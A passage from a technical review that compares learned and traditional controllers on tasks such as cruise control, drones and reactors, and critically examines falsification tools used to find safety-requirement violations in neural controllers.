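At a weight of 2, energy use differed by about 2% among the three methods. Switching to the hard limit raised energy use by 7% for MPC and by 30% or more for the learned controllers. MPC at weight 2 therefore used 23% less energy than SAC with the hard limit, and someone who saw only that comparison might credit the algorithm for a difference that comes mostly from the weights.

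Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation affects energy use more than the algorithm does. The algorithm still affected comfort, since both learned controllers left about twice as much discomfort as MPC at the same weight. Part of that difference may come from the forecasts the controllers received. MPC had exact forecasts for the next 24 hours, including the heat given off by the occupants. The learned controllers had forecasts for only a few moments in the next 12 hours, and none for the occupants' heat.

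### Average error and largest error

The ranking of two controllers can also reverse when the performance measure changes. In this invented example, with errors in centimetres, controller A responds quickly but keeps a small error, while controller B responds slowly and then removes the error completely.

| Controller | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
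| A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 6 |

B has the lower mean error, but A has the lower maximum. If the requirement is to stay within 5 cm, only A meets it. Which controller has the lower mean also depends on the length of the test. Over the first two seconds alone, A's mean is 3 cm and B's is 4.5 cm.

Kunapuli and colleagues found a similar pattern in their drones. The learned controller recovered faster from a disturbance but kept a slight offset, whereas the geometric controller's error went to zero. They write that the geometric controller earns a higher reward, but their results support this only for the arm-carrying drone. On the plain quadrotor, the learned controller earned a reward of 14.20, compared with 13.45 for the geometric controller, and had lower average errors in position and heading.

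Speed mattered most when the arm-carrying drone had to catch a thrown ball. When the drone had 1.09 seconds to reach the ball, the learned controller caught every ball and the geometric controller caught 37%. When it had almost two seconds, both caught at least 97%. The geometric controller uses the state of the drone's centre of mass, so Kunapuli and colleagues also trained a policy on that state alone. That policy caught 75% in the 1.09-second test, which suggests that the difference in information explains only part of the gap between the two controllers.

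In Zhao and colleagues' tank problem, the electricity bill included a charge based on the single hour of highest demand. The tuned rule cut that peak from 279 to 209 kW. The DRL controller cut it only to 275 kW, although its total bill was lower. The charge depends on only one hour in a week, which gives a learning algorithm little to learn from.

### The Hertfordshire study

The widest of these comparisons comes from the University of Hertfordshire. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, tested four DRL algorithms on four plants: DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the plant and plans ahead with it. Their baseline was a linear quadratic integral (LQI) controller. It multiplies the plant's state and the accumulated error by fixed gains, which the engineer computes from a linear model to minimise

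$$J = \int \left(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\right) dt$$

Here $x$ contains the plant's state and the accumulated error, $u$ is the command, and $Q$ and $R$ are the weights on error and control effort. The DRL controllers' reward was the negative of the same cost, and they observed the same quantities as the LQI controller.

The plants were a chemical reactor whose output first moves in the wrong direction, two masses joined by a spring, an underwater vehicle (heading control), and a 27-gram quadrotor (height control). Each table cell gives the LQI result, then the range across the four DRL controllers. Settling time is the time until the output stays within 2% of its final value.

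| Plant | Settling time (s) | Overshoot (%) | Accumulated squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 7.7; 3.3–8.1 | 0; 0–34.5 | 2.0; 1.0–1.2 |
| Two masses | 5.7; 7.7–10.7 | 11.2; 0.3–8.8 | 6.0; 7.1–8.6 |
| Underwater vehicle | 6.6; 2.8–4.5 | 5.5; 3.9–10.1 | 15.2; 1.7–7.4 |
| Quadrotor, simulated | 4.9; 2.6–4.1 | 17.0; 33.2–49.9 | 0.8; 1.2–2.3 |
| Quadrotor, real | 3.6; 3.0–4.3 | 30.0; 21.7–28.7 | 1.6; 1.8–2.3 |

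DRL had its clearest advantage on the underwater vehicle, the only strongly nonlinear plant in the set. On the two masses, LQI tracked the target more accurately but used two to three times as much control effort. On the quadrotor, LQI had the least overshoot in simulation and the most on the real machine, so even a matched comparison in simulation may rank controllers wrongly for hardware.

Agyei and colleagues also added disturbances and sensor noise. Every controller stayed stable on the reactor, the two masses and the underwater vehicle. But on the underwater vehicle, the learned controllers' rudder commands changed more than ten times as much in total as the LQI controller's, which would wear out a real rudder faster. LQI also had a larger gain margin, a standard measure of robustness. On the two masses, the feedback strength could rise about elevenfold before the LQI loop became unstable,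 but only by 18% to 39% with the learned controllers. Gain margin is defined for linear systems, so the figures for the networks are approximations.

The ranking reversed in a harsher test on the underwater vehicle. This test combined a larger turn, limits on the rudder's angle and speed, dynamics missing from the model, a disturbance and noise. The LQI controller oscillated with growing amplitude. All four learned controllers kept the vehicle stable, with overshoots of 20% to 58%, although they had not been trained for these conditions.

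The LQI controller failed because of windup, the same problem as in the cruise-control example, and had no standard protection against it. The networks' outputs could never exceed the permitted range. The test shows that an unprotected linear controller is fragile near its actuator limits, but gives little evidence of how a competently protected one would compare. Agyei and colleagues caution against reading the result as a win over dedicated robust control.

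Tuning was also unequal. Agyei and colleagues used the same LQI weights on every plant to avoid favouring the baseline, but they adapted the learning settings to each task and reported the best of five training runs for each DRL algorithm. Using the same cost function doesn't fully solve this problem. On a linear plant without actuator limits, an LQI controller already minimises that cost, so the faster learned responses on the reactor probably reflect a different compromise between speed and control effort. An engineer could have made the LQI controller faster by changing its weights.

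Agyei and colleagues conclude that, even with these advantages, DRL doesn't do much better on standard tasks than simple feedback with integral action. They see more promise for it in problems where classical methods reach their limits.

### Computing time, model error and the training range

In an older study, *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) tested these three factors on a single task, adaptive cruise control. They trained a DDPG controller and built an MPC controller using the same simplified car model. Both controllers minimised the same cost function, which gave equal weight to the gap error, the control effort and the jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). To keep the comparison even, they left out hard constraints, although the ability to handle them is one of the main reasons for using MPC.

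With a five-second horizon, MPC matched the best possible solution, but one simulated run took 182 seconds of computing, compared with 0.7 seconds for the network. Shorter horizons could fail abruptly. In one test, the objective value was 2% above the optimum with a horizon of 2.8 seconds and almost 15 times the optimum with 2.7 seconds. In Liebeskind and colleagues' study of a heated house, MPC took about four seconds per decision and the networks took 22 millionths of a second. Four seconds is harmless when decisions are 15 minutes apart, but the same program would be too slow for a drone.

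Lin and colleagues trained the network on initial gap errors of up to 5 metres in either direction. Within that range, its cost was 5.8% above the optimum. When another car cut in and left the gap 10 to 20 metres too short, the network's cost rose to 17.2% above the optimum, and the excess grew as the test moved further outside the training range. MPC stayed at the optimum because its model was still correct.

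Errors in the model had the opposite effect. Lin and colleagues moved both controllers to a detailed simulation of a Toyota Prius, which included a 0.2-second delay and a limit on engine power that the simplified model lacked. Over three standard driving patterns, MPC's cost was 7.5% to 52% higher than the DRL controller's, largely because its commands were much more abrupt. But the MPC car kept its distance better in all three. In the most aggressive pattern, it came at most 1.2 metres closer than the desired gap, compared with 2.2 metres for the DRL car. A designer who cared mainly about distance would have preferred MPC.

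Lin and colleagues knew the length of the delay, and the MPC controller might have performed better if its model had included it. The result shows how MPC performs with an uncorrected model error.

Kunapuli and colleagues found that learned controllers can be far more sensitive to model error than this. They first varied a quadrotor's mass, inertia and thrust. The learned controller's score fell from 14.20 to 13.35, and the geometric controller's fell from 13.45 to 12.01. Then they added realistic motors, with delayed response and limited power. The learned controller's score fell to 2.94, while the geometric controller still scored 12.71. The network had probably learned to jump between extreme commands, which worked in the simple simulation but which realistic motors can't follow. After it was retrained with the realistic motors, the learned controller scored 13.05, slightly more than the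 geometric controller.

### Where each kind of controller tends to win

Traditional controllers tend to do best when engineers have a good model or a well-tested rule, and when the machine has to settle exactly on its target. MPC with an accurate model also performs better than a neural network in situations that the network's training didn't cover. When a cost depends on one extreme moment, as the demand charge does, designs that address that moment explicitly have an advantage. DRL also has difficulty with several hard limits at once. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes a chemical process with such limits, for which standard methods struggle to find a suitable policy.

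Learned controllers tend to do best when the task needs very fast reactions, when the plant is strongly nonlinear and the alternative is a linear controller, or when an MPC solver can't handle the true objective or finish in time. They also do better when trained on the variations they will meet in use. The case for them is strongest for vehicles at their physical limits. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on safety systems for cars, calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach there, citing racing results in which it beat both expert humans and advanced MPC.

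The studies' results differ most on model error. Learned controllers handled it better than traditional ones in the cruise-control, drone-racing and Hertfordshire experiments, but the quadrotor policy failed with realistic motors. Training on varied conditions explains only part of the difference, because Lin and colleagues' network was never trained with a delay and still tolerated one. The choice of traditional controller may explain more, since the racing controllers had no thrust in reserve and the LQI controller had no protection against windup, whereas the geometric controller lost little performance when the motors changed.

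Results for buildings conflict as well. In one of the earlier comparisons that Liebeskind and colleagues list, DRL achieved 62% of MPC's cost savings. In another, the two were nearly equal, with energy savings of 7.1% for SAC and 7.2% to 8.4% for MPC. In a third, reinforcement learning beat a linear MPC controller that had imperfect predictions. In their own study of a single house, MPC balanced energy and comfort better in the two cold test periods, and SAC did so in the mildest.

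## What falsification found on the nine systems

Falsification uses the robustness value of each run to choose the next input, while random sampling chooses inputs without using earlier results. Song and colleagues applied falsification to all 32 controllers in their benchmark. For 8 of the 9 traditional controllers but only 11 of the 23 AI controllers, at least one search found an input that made the system violate its requirement. The other 12 AI controllers may be safe, or their violations may only be hard to find.

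### How the search works

A falsification tool treats the system as a black box. It sees the input signal and the resulting behaviour, but nothing of the controller's inner workings. Each attempt follows the same steps:

1. Propose an input, such as a pattern of acceleration for the lead car.
2. Simulate the system with that input.
3. Compute the robustness value of the requirement.
4. If the value is negative, stop and report the input as a counterexample.
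5. Otherwise, use the values so far to propose an input that is likely to score lower, and repeat until the budget of simulations runs out.

An input signal can have infinitely many shapes, so the tools describe it with a few numbers. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a car with an automatic transmission whose speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The tool varies seven throttle values, evenly spaced over 50 seconds, and three brake values, and fills in the signals between them. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, and the robustness value is about 0.4. With full throttle at all seven points, the speed reaches 120.2 and the value is about −0.2, so this run is a counterexample. A pass-or-fail test would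 report the first run only as a pass, while the robustness value shows that it was a near miss and that similar inputs are worth trying.

Describing the input this way also limits what the search can find. The throttle points are more than eight seconds apart, so however long the search runs, it cannot find a failure that requires a quick press of the pedal.

The yearly ARCH competition includes the same speed requirement. In the 2025 results (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*), purely random sampling never broke it in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. Keeping the throttle high breaks the requirement, but a random sampler has to draw several high values at once to do this. On a limit for the same car's engine speed, random sampling broke the limit in all ten attempts, after about eight simulations on average. A random baseline therefore makes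 a search result easier to interpret, and Song and colleagues' search results don't include one.

### The two tools and four solvers

Breach and S-TaLiRo are the standard falsification tools. Each runs the simulations, computes the robustness values and leaves the choice of the next input to an optimisation algorithm, called a solver. Song and colleagues used two solvers in each tool:

- **Global Nelder-Mead (GNM, in Breach)** keeps a small group of inputs and repeatedly replaces the worst one with a point on the far side of the others. It does this from several starting places.
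- **CMA-ES (in Breach)** draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the inputs that scored lowest.
- **Simulated annealing (SA, in S-TaLiRo)** makes random changes to the current input. It sometimes accepts a change for the worse, which helps it to leave a dead end, but does so less and less often.
- **SOAR (stochastic optimisation with adaptive restart, in S-TaLiRo)** fits a statistical model to the robustness values so far, uses it to pick promising inputs, and starts again elsewhere when progress stalls.

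All four need some way out of a local minimum, an input whose neighbours all score higher even though lower values exist elsewhere.

Each solver made 30 attempts on each controller, for a total of 3,840, with hard safety as the only requirement. The falsification rate is the share of attempts in which the solver found a violation. Each attempt was limited to 300 simulations. The limit may be this low partly because some simulations are slow. With the rocket's MPC controller, one simulation took between 52 and 84 seconds on average, depending on the solver, so an unsuccessful attempt would have lasted roughly four to seven hours.

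### Results by system

The table adds up the four solvers' results. Each number is the count of successful attempts out of 120.

| System | Traditional controller | AI controllers with violations | AI controllers without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 21 | DDPG 2, TD3 41, SAC 11 | None |
| Lane keeping | 111 | PPO 117, A2C 119, SAC 118 | DDPG |
| Automatic parking | 0 | DDPG 120, TD3 120 | None |
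| Chemical reactor | 118 | None | DDPG, PPO, TD3 |
| Rocket landing | 58 | DDPG 120 | None |
| Fuel control | 20 | PPO 40, A2C 34 | DDPG |
| Wind turbine | 80 | None | DDPG, PPO |
| Steam condenser | 120 | None | DDPG, PPO, A2C |
| Water tank | 120 | None | DDPG, TD3 |

The totals of 8 out of 9 and 11 out of 23 are not quite comparable, because most systems had several AI controllers and only one traditional controller. DDPG is the only learning algorithm with a controller in every system. The solvers broke 3 of the 9 DDPG controllers and 8 of the 9 traditional ones, so the AI controllers still did better when each system counts once. The other algorithms did worse than DDPG, as the solvers broke 8 of their 14 controllers, including both SAC controllers.

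Parking is the only system where the AI controllers had violations and the traditional controller had none. On the reactor, the MPC controller failed in 118 of 120 attempts, while the three AI controllers failed in none. This fits the random-input results, where the MPC controller had a small average error but a large maximum error.

The search also found failures that random inputs had missed. The lane-keeping MPC controller stayed within its limit in all 100 random runs, but the solvers made it exceed that limit in 111 of 120 attempts, after an average of 31 to 115 simulations, depending on the solver.

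The counts don't reflect how serious the violations were. An attempt ends at the first negative robustness value, so a car that comes one centimetre too close counts as much as one that crashes. A falsification rate measures how easily a particular solver finds a failure within its budget, not the probability of failure in use, because the solver may find an input that would almost never occur on a road.

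### How much depends on the solver

For some controllers, the result depended almost entirely on the solver. The next table gives successful attempts out of 30.

| Controller | GNM | CMA-ES | SA | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine, traditional | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Fuel control, traditional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
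| Cruise control, traditional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

On the wind turbine, CMA-ES found no violations with any of the three controllers, although two other solvers found violations with the traditional controller every time.

In fuel control, both Breach solvers broke the PPO and A2C controllers but not the traditional one, while both S-TaLiRo solvers broke only the traditional one. The difference may therefore come as much from how each tool was set up to construct its inputs as from how the solvers search. GNM needed only six or seven simulations on average to break the PPO and A2C controllers. That is too few for much gradual improvement, so its success probably came mostly from its starting inputs.

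Song and colleagues observe that each solver failed to falsify at least one controller that another solver falsified, and write that this "proves the famous no free lunch theorem in optimization". But experiments can't prove that theorem, which is a mathematical result that Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. Under the theorem, no search algorithm does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible objective functions. This would still hold if one solver had won on every system in the benchmark, because real control systems give rise to only a tiny and unusual share of those functions.

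The observation is also less certain than it sounds. CMA-ES counts as unable to break the cruise-control DDPG controller and GNM counts as able to, but GNM succeeded in only one of 30 attempts. A solver with a true success rate of one in 30 would fail in all 30 attempts about 36% of the time. GNM broke 18 of the 19 controllers that any solver broke, missing only the traditional fuel controller. CMA-ES and SA each broke 16, and SOAR broke 13. Running GNM together with either S-TaLiRo solver would have found a violation in all 19.

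### Conflicts with the random-input results

Song and colleagues write that they ran falsification only on systems that never violated hard safety on random inputs, but four controllers don't fit that description. The condenser's PID controller, both parking AI controllers and the rocket's DDPG controller each failed in all 120 attempts, after an average of one simulation. A controller that fails on practically every first input is unlikely to have passed 100 random runs. Song and colleagues also reported in their first experiment that the condenser's PID controller overshot its limit and that the parking DDPG controller broke hard safety.

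They may have applied the rule to whole systems. At least one controller in each of the nine systems never failed on random inputs, so every system would qualify, along with all its controllers. In any case, those four controllers account for 480 of the 1,490 successful attempts, almost a third. In these attempts the solver had no earlier robustness values to learn from, so their success is evidence of a bad controller but doesn't measure the quality of the search.

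The wind turbine's AI controllers broke the pitch limit many times on random inputs, but the falsification search found no violations in 240 attempts of 300 simulations each. The search tested a DDPG and a PPO controller, while the random runs used a DDPG and a TD3 controller. This difference might explain the PPO result, but not the DDPG result.

A weak search can't explain the difference either. According to Song and colleagues, these solvers generally begin by sampling inputs at random. If the DDPG controller failed on one random input in ten and the first input of each attempt was random, the chance that all 120 first inputs would pass is about three in a million. The two experiments must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps in the range or shape of the wind signals or the controller version.

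The parking results also suggest that the two experiments used different inputs. The AI controllers rarely broke their limit on random inputs, but failed on the first input of almost every search. The input is the car's starting position, so a wider range of positions in the search could explain this result. Until someone compares the input settings of the two experiments, the turbine and parking results are poor evidence about either the controllers or the solvers.

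### Weak test or safe controller?

Falsification found no violations in twelve AI controllers after 120 attempts on each. An attempt that finds no violation uses its whole simulation budget, so each controller went through about 36,000 simulations. These controllers may have no failures, or the search may have been too weak to find them.

In their paper, Song and colleagues stress the first explanation. They conclude that falsification falls short on AI controllers and call for tools that use the neural network's structure. The project page *RQ2* also attributes failed searches partly to the search method, and suggests that AI controllers may create more local minima where a solver can get stuck. But it treats some failed searches as a sign of good control. It counts those on the reactor as evidence for the AI controllers "to a certain extent", and cites the condenser and the water tank as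 cases where AI controllers are better than PID.

If the search is weak, a clean result gives an engineer no reason to trust a neural network, but if the controllers are safe, it counts in their favour. In the second case, the experiment also gives no reason to think that falsification works badly on AI controllers.

Some of the results are evidence against the idea that the solvers are generally weak at breaking neural networks. In lane keeping, all four solvers broke the PPO, A2C and SAC controllers in nearly every attempt, and each solver needed fewer simulations for them than for the MPC controller. Among controllers that at least one solver broke, the solvers succeeded in 68% of attempts on the traditional ones and 64% on the AI ones. Without the four controllers that failed immediately, the figures are 63% and 50%. The AI controllers were somewhat harder to break by this measure, but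 the percentages exclude any controller whose failures every solver missed, which is the case in dispute.

For the condenser and the water tank, safe control is the more likely explanation, because the PID controllers' overshoot on random inputs gives a visible physical reason for the difference. The evidence is weaker for the reactor's three AI controllers and for the DDPG controllers in lane keeping and fuel control. GNM's record suggests that it would have found most failures of ordinary difficulty, but any failures that all four solvers miss may be unusually hard to find.

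The 2025 ARCH results include such a case. One system is a steam condenser with a different neural controller, a recurrent network. The controller must keep the pressure within a band half as wide as the one in Song and colleagues' requirement. A tool called FReaK, which builds a simplified model of the system from its simulations, found a violation in all ten attempts, after an average of 45 simulations. The other tools with reported results for the same type of input never found one, though most of them had up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. If FReaK had not taken part, the controller would have looked as safe as the twelve in Song and colleagues' table.

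### How to tell the explanations apart

Planting faults in a controller would be a direct way to test how well the solvers search. An engineer could alter the reactor's DDPG controller so that a small, known set of inputs causes a violation, then count how often each solver finds it. The solvers' failure to break the original controller would be much stronger evidence that it meets its requirements if they found the planted faults in nearly every attempt, but very weak evidence if they missed them. Khandait and colleagues describe a step in this direction. The 2025 competition added five artificial systems, which were generated by a program that trains models on signals satisfying a chosen STL formula. These systems are useful for comparing tools, but they are not working controllers with a known defect.

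A stronger search could settle some cases by finding a violation. The competition allows up to 1,500 simulations, five times the limit Song and colleagues used, though different input shapes might matter as much as more simulations. A search that used the neural network's structure, as Song and colleagues propose, might also find failures that a black-box search misses. Anyone with the model can check a counterexample by simulating the same input again. The competition's organisers do this routinely, and could not confirm some of the violations one tool reported because that tool does not check what happens between its sampling points.

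The lowest robustness value from each failed attempt would help even without new searches. The published table omits these values, but the scripts in the *Replication Package* save them for all 30 attempts. The condenser's pressure must stay within 0.5 of its reference, so a lowest value of 0.4 means the error never exceeded 0.1. If all four solvers levelled off near 0.4, the controller probably has a real margin. If the values were close to zero and still falling at the 300th simulation, more simulations would probably find a violation.

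Only a proof can rule out violations for every permitted input. Song and colleagues note that proof methods scale poorly, so researchers have usually evaluated them on simpler systems than these.

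## Search methods built for AI controllers

For twelve neural controllers in the nine-system benchmark, no search found a failure. Researchers have given several reasons why standard falsification might miss failures in controllers like these, and have built new tools to address them. Some of these tools have found failures in neural controllers where a standard tool found none in any attempt.

### Why the search might miss failures

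A solver relies on the robustness value to fall gradually as the input gets closer to a violation. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues point out that STL's nested minimum and maximum operations make the value non-smooth and non-convex, so it can change slope abruptly and have several local minima. It can also stay flat when the input changes. Suppose a car's smallest margin over the safe distance is 2 metres, ten seconds into a run, and its margin at 40 seconds is 6 metres. If a change in the input cuts the later margin to 3 metres, the robustness value stays at 2, so the solver can't detect that the run has moved closer to a failure.

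When a signal moves in steps, the robustness value has long flat stretches. For example, one group of requirements for a car with an automatic transmission is that each gear, once engaged, must stay engaged for 2.5 seconds. Because the gear is a whole number, the robustness value stays at fixed levels such as 0.5, and the solver can't use it to tell which way to search. ATheNA, a tool in the yearly ARCH competition, combines the robustness value with a second score that an engineer writes by hand. According to *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), the ATheNA team gave the robustness value a weight of zero for two of the four gear requirements.

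No neural network controls that transmission, so flat stretches are not unique to AI controllers. Xie, Song and colleagues (2023) write in *Mosaic* that falsification easily gets stuck in local minima on AI controllers, but they cite the nine-system benchmark paper, which only suggested this. Their own results are better evidence. They ran Breach and random sampling on 16 problems, each pairing a neural controller with a requirement. Breach did better than random sampling on nine problems and worse on three. On one controller for the chemical reactor, random sampling found a violation in all 30 attempts and Breach in only 18. When a guided search does worse than random sampling, the robustness value has probably led it away from the failures. But this happened in a minority of cases, and the experiment included no traditional controllers, so it can't show whether neural networks make the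 problem more common.

Large networks can also be slow to run. Shi and colleagues timed PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, on a simulated self-driving car. Over 50 attempts, the network took 409 of the 519 seconds, and the simulation of the car took 74. The car has only two state variables, its heading and its distance from the centre of the road, so simulating it takes little computation. With a more detailed plant or an MPC controller, the network may account for little of the time. Slowness can't directly explain the twelve clean results, because Song and colleagues limited each attempt by the number of simulations, not time.

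A search can miss some of the limits in a combined requirement. The self-driving car must keep its heading within 90 degrees of the road's direction and stay within 2 metres of the centre line, which makes four limits, counting left and right separately. PSY-TaLiRo's 50 attempts broke only the two heading limits. Differences in units make this worse, which Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues (2023) call the scale problem in *ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report*. If an engine is 400 revolutions per minute below its limit and the car's speed is 10 units below its own, the score for "and" is the smaller margin, 10. The engine could speed up by another 390 revolutions per minute without changing the score. This problem matters little for the twelve clean controllers, since each hard safety requirement in the benchmark limits a single quantity.

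Standard falsification ignores the network's inner workings. *FalsifAI* (2023), which describes a tool of the same name, argues that this is a weakness because a tester can't tell whether the search has explored enough of the network's internal behaviour.

### FalsifAI and neuron coverage

Software testers often measure coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run. This measure is useless for a neural network, which runs the same calculations for every input. Researchers therefore count neurons instead, and treat a neuron as covered once some test has activated it. A controller's network runs hundreds of times in a single simulation, so FalsifAI also takes account of how each neuron behaves over time. It has eight criteria:

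| What the criteria look at | Criteria | A neuron is covered when its output |
|---|---|---|
| One moment | Instant; instant top-k | Passes a threshold, or is among the k highest |
| A duration | Timed; timed top-k | Stays in that condition for a set time |
| Change | Positive and negative differential | Rises or falls by a set amount within an interval |
| Change | Monotonic increase and decrease | Keeps rising or falling throughout an interval |

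The tool searches in two loops. The outer loop takes an input from a queue, and the inner loop changes that input step by step to lower the robustness value, as an ordinary solver does. If a new input covers neurons that no earlier input had covered, the tool adds it to the queue and later uses it as a starting point.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues describe an earlier version in *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems*. It had four criteria and raised the falsification rate in preliminary tests on cruise control. The full test covered three systems (cruise control, fuel control and an electrical power converter), six requirements and 18 neural controllers. In a poster on the work, they report that FalsifAI clearly outperformed Breach and S-TaLiRo. They also compared it with a variant guided by coverage of the input space, which favours inputs unlike those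 already tried and ignores the neurons. They conclude that neuron coverage is the better guide, although FalsifAI did not always beat this variant.

That exception matters because the variant needs no access to the neural network. Where it does as well as FalsifAI, FalsifAI's advantage over Breach must come from searching more widely, and using information about the neurons adds no further benefit.

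There are wider doubts about neuron coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the approach. It describes the underlying assumption that exploring more of a network's behaviour makes errors easier to find, and lists the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. Controllers add another reason for doubt, because their safety requirements concern the plant, not the network. A test drive might activate every neuron without bringing the car near danger, and a crash might involve only neurons that earlier tests had already covered.

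### Synthify's simplified controller

Shi and colleagues designed their tool, Synthify, to deal with slow networks and combined requirements. It replaces the network with a proxy, a simple formula that issues similar commands. For the self-driving car, the proxy computes the steering command $\delta$ from the heading $\eta$ and the distance $d$ from the centre line:

$$\delta = 0.207\,\eta - 0.313\,d - 0.272$$

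The tool works as follows:

1. Fit the proxy by making random changes to its coefficients and moving them towards values that match the network's commands better.
2. Choose one limit from the combined requirement. Nine times out of ten the choice is random, and otherwise Synthify takes the limit that has come closest to a violation so far.
3. Search for a violation of that limit by simulated annealing, with the proxy in control.
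4. Repeat any violation with the real network in control. If the network passes, adjust the proxy to match it better on that input.

Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo on eight systems with DDPG controllers. They gave each tool 50 attempts per system to find a violation and repeated the whole experiment ten times. Synthify found a violation in every attempt.

| System | PSY-TaLiRo's success rate | Time to first violation, PSY-TaLiRo | Time to first violation, Synthify |
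|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 99.8% | 6.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Pendulum | 0% | None found | Not compared |
| Quadcopter | 99.0% | 8.3 s | 4.1 s |
| Self-driving car | 96.2% | 15.4 s | 5.5 s |
| Lane keeping | 0% | None found | Not compared |
| Four-car platoon | 42.0% | 129.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Eight-car platoon | 0% | None found | Not compared |
| Oscillator | 99.0% | 6.8 s | 1.3 s |

Shi and colleagues summarise these results by saying that Synthify had an 83.5% higher success rate and found the first violation 12.8 times faster. The 83.5% is a relative increase, with the average rate rising from 54.5% to 100%, or by 45.5 percentage points. The speedup covers only the five systems where both tools succeeded, and most of it comes from the four-car platoon. Without that system, Synthify was about three times faster.

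Shi and colleagues also removed parts of Synthify to see what each contributes. Without the proxy, the success rate fell to 51.7%, and the time for 50 attempts rose from 97 to 781 seconds. Without the step that chooses individual limits, Synthify still succeeded every time, but it found violations of 46% of the separate limits, compared with 84% for the full tool and 35% for PSY-TaLiRo.

The proxy's effect on the success rate is surprising, because both versions made the same number of attempts. The proxy must help the search in some way other than speed. A linear formula may give a smoother robustness value, with fewer places for the search to get stuck, but Shi and colleagues did not test this. The proxy doesn't have to match the network closely, since the proxies' commands differed from the networks' by 19% of the output range on average.

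Shi and colleagues took the eight systems from a set of 15 and left out the other seven because they had never failed in earlier experiments. The pendulum, lane-keeping and eight-car controllers were therefore known to be unsafe, yet PSY-TaLiRo found no failures in 500 attempts on each. This is close to the test with planted faults that would show how far a clean result can be trusted, and PSY-TaLiRo's clean results for these three controllers were no evidence of safety. However, PSY-TaLiRo used only simulated annealing here, while Song and colleagues also had three other solvers.

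Synthify's perfect score comes only from controllers with known failures, so it doesn't show what the tool would find in controllers that look safe.

### Mosaic's map of the system

Xie and colleagues' tool, Mosaic, guides the search with a simplified map of the whole system. To make the map, they simulate 20,000 random inputs, compress the system's state to three numbers and divide the range of each into ten intervals. This gives up to a thousand cells, and a later step divides some of them further. Mosaic counts how often the system moves from one cell to another under each command, and marks a cell as unsafe if any state in it violates or nearly violates the requirement.

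Mosaic's search has two loops, like FalsifAI's. For each new input, Mosaic finds the cell that the system has reached after five seconds. It then uses the map to compute the probability that the system will enter an unsafe cell within the next ten steps. If the probability exceeds 80%, Mosaic adds the input to the queue of starting points.

Xie and colleagues tested nine neural controllers, some trained by DRL and others by supervised learning, for cruise control, fuel control and the chemical reactor. They compared Mosaic with random sampling, Breach (using CMA-ES) and a variant of Mosaic that fills the queue with random inputs instead of using the map. Mosaic did best on 13 of the 16 problems. The next table gives successful attempts out of 30 for the requirement that the car keep its safe distance.

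| Cruise controller | Random | Breach | Variant without the map | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| SAC | 6 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| TD3 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 22 |
| Supervised, 3 layers | 5 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Supervised, 4 layers | 2 | 4 | 19 | 20 |

The first three entries for the variant may be wrong, because their average times and simulation counts also appear, identical to the decimal, in Mosaic's results for another cruise-control requirement. One of the two sets is probably a copying error. On the two supervised networks, which don't have this problem, Breach succeeded in 4 of 60 attempts, the variant in 29 and Mosaic in 34. Most of the improvement therefore came from restarting the search in many places, and the map added a little more. FalsifAI's comparison with input-space coverage suggests the same.

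Mosaic also needs 20,000 simulations to build each map. Its successful searches took about 50 to 110 simulations on average, but these counts leave out the simulations used for the map. A tester could check those 20,000 runs for violations before starting any search.

The reactor results affect how to interpret the twelve controllers in which tests found no violations. Song and colleagues required the concentration to stay within 0.5 of its target and found no violations with the DDPG and TD3 controllers. Xie and colleagues set the limit at 0.35, over a slightly shorter period, and random sampling found a violation by their DDPG controller in every attempt. They may not have used the same networks as the benchmark. If the networks are similar, the benchmark's DDPG controller passed because the limit was lenient, and its errors regularly exceed two thirds of what that limit allows.

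### Language models as falsifiers

A conventional solver has no information about the system before its first simulation. A large language model can use the names of the signals, and may infer that full throttle makes a car go faster. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built LLM-Falsifier on this idea. Its prompt contains the requirement and the names and ranges of the input signals. For each of the last ten inputs tried, it also gives the robustness value, some of the system's output, and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness value. The language model proposes one new input, a simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

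With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the tool ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements from the 2025 ARCH competition. It used at most 100 simulations per attempt, compared with 1,500 for the competitors. On six requirements, it found a violation with the first simulation in every attempt.

To measure how much the names helped, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, a prompt with only numbered inputs and robustness values. On the transmission's speed limit, the model needed 25 simulations on average and failed in one of ten attempts. When the prompt included the names and the requirement, it succeeded every time and needed 1.4 simulations on average.

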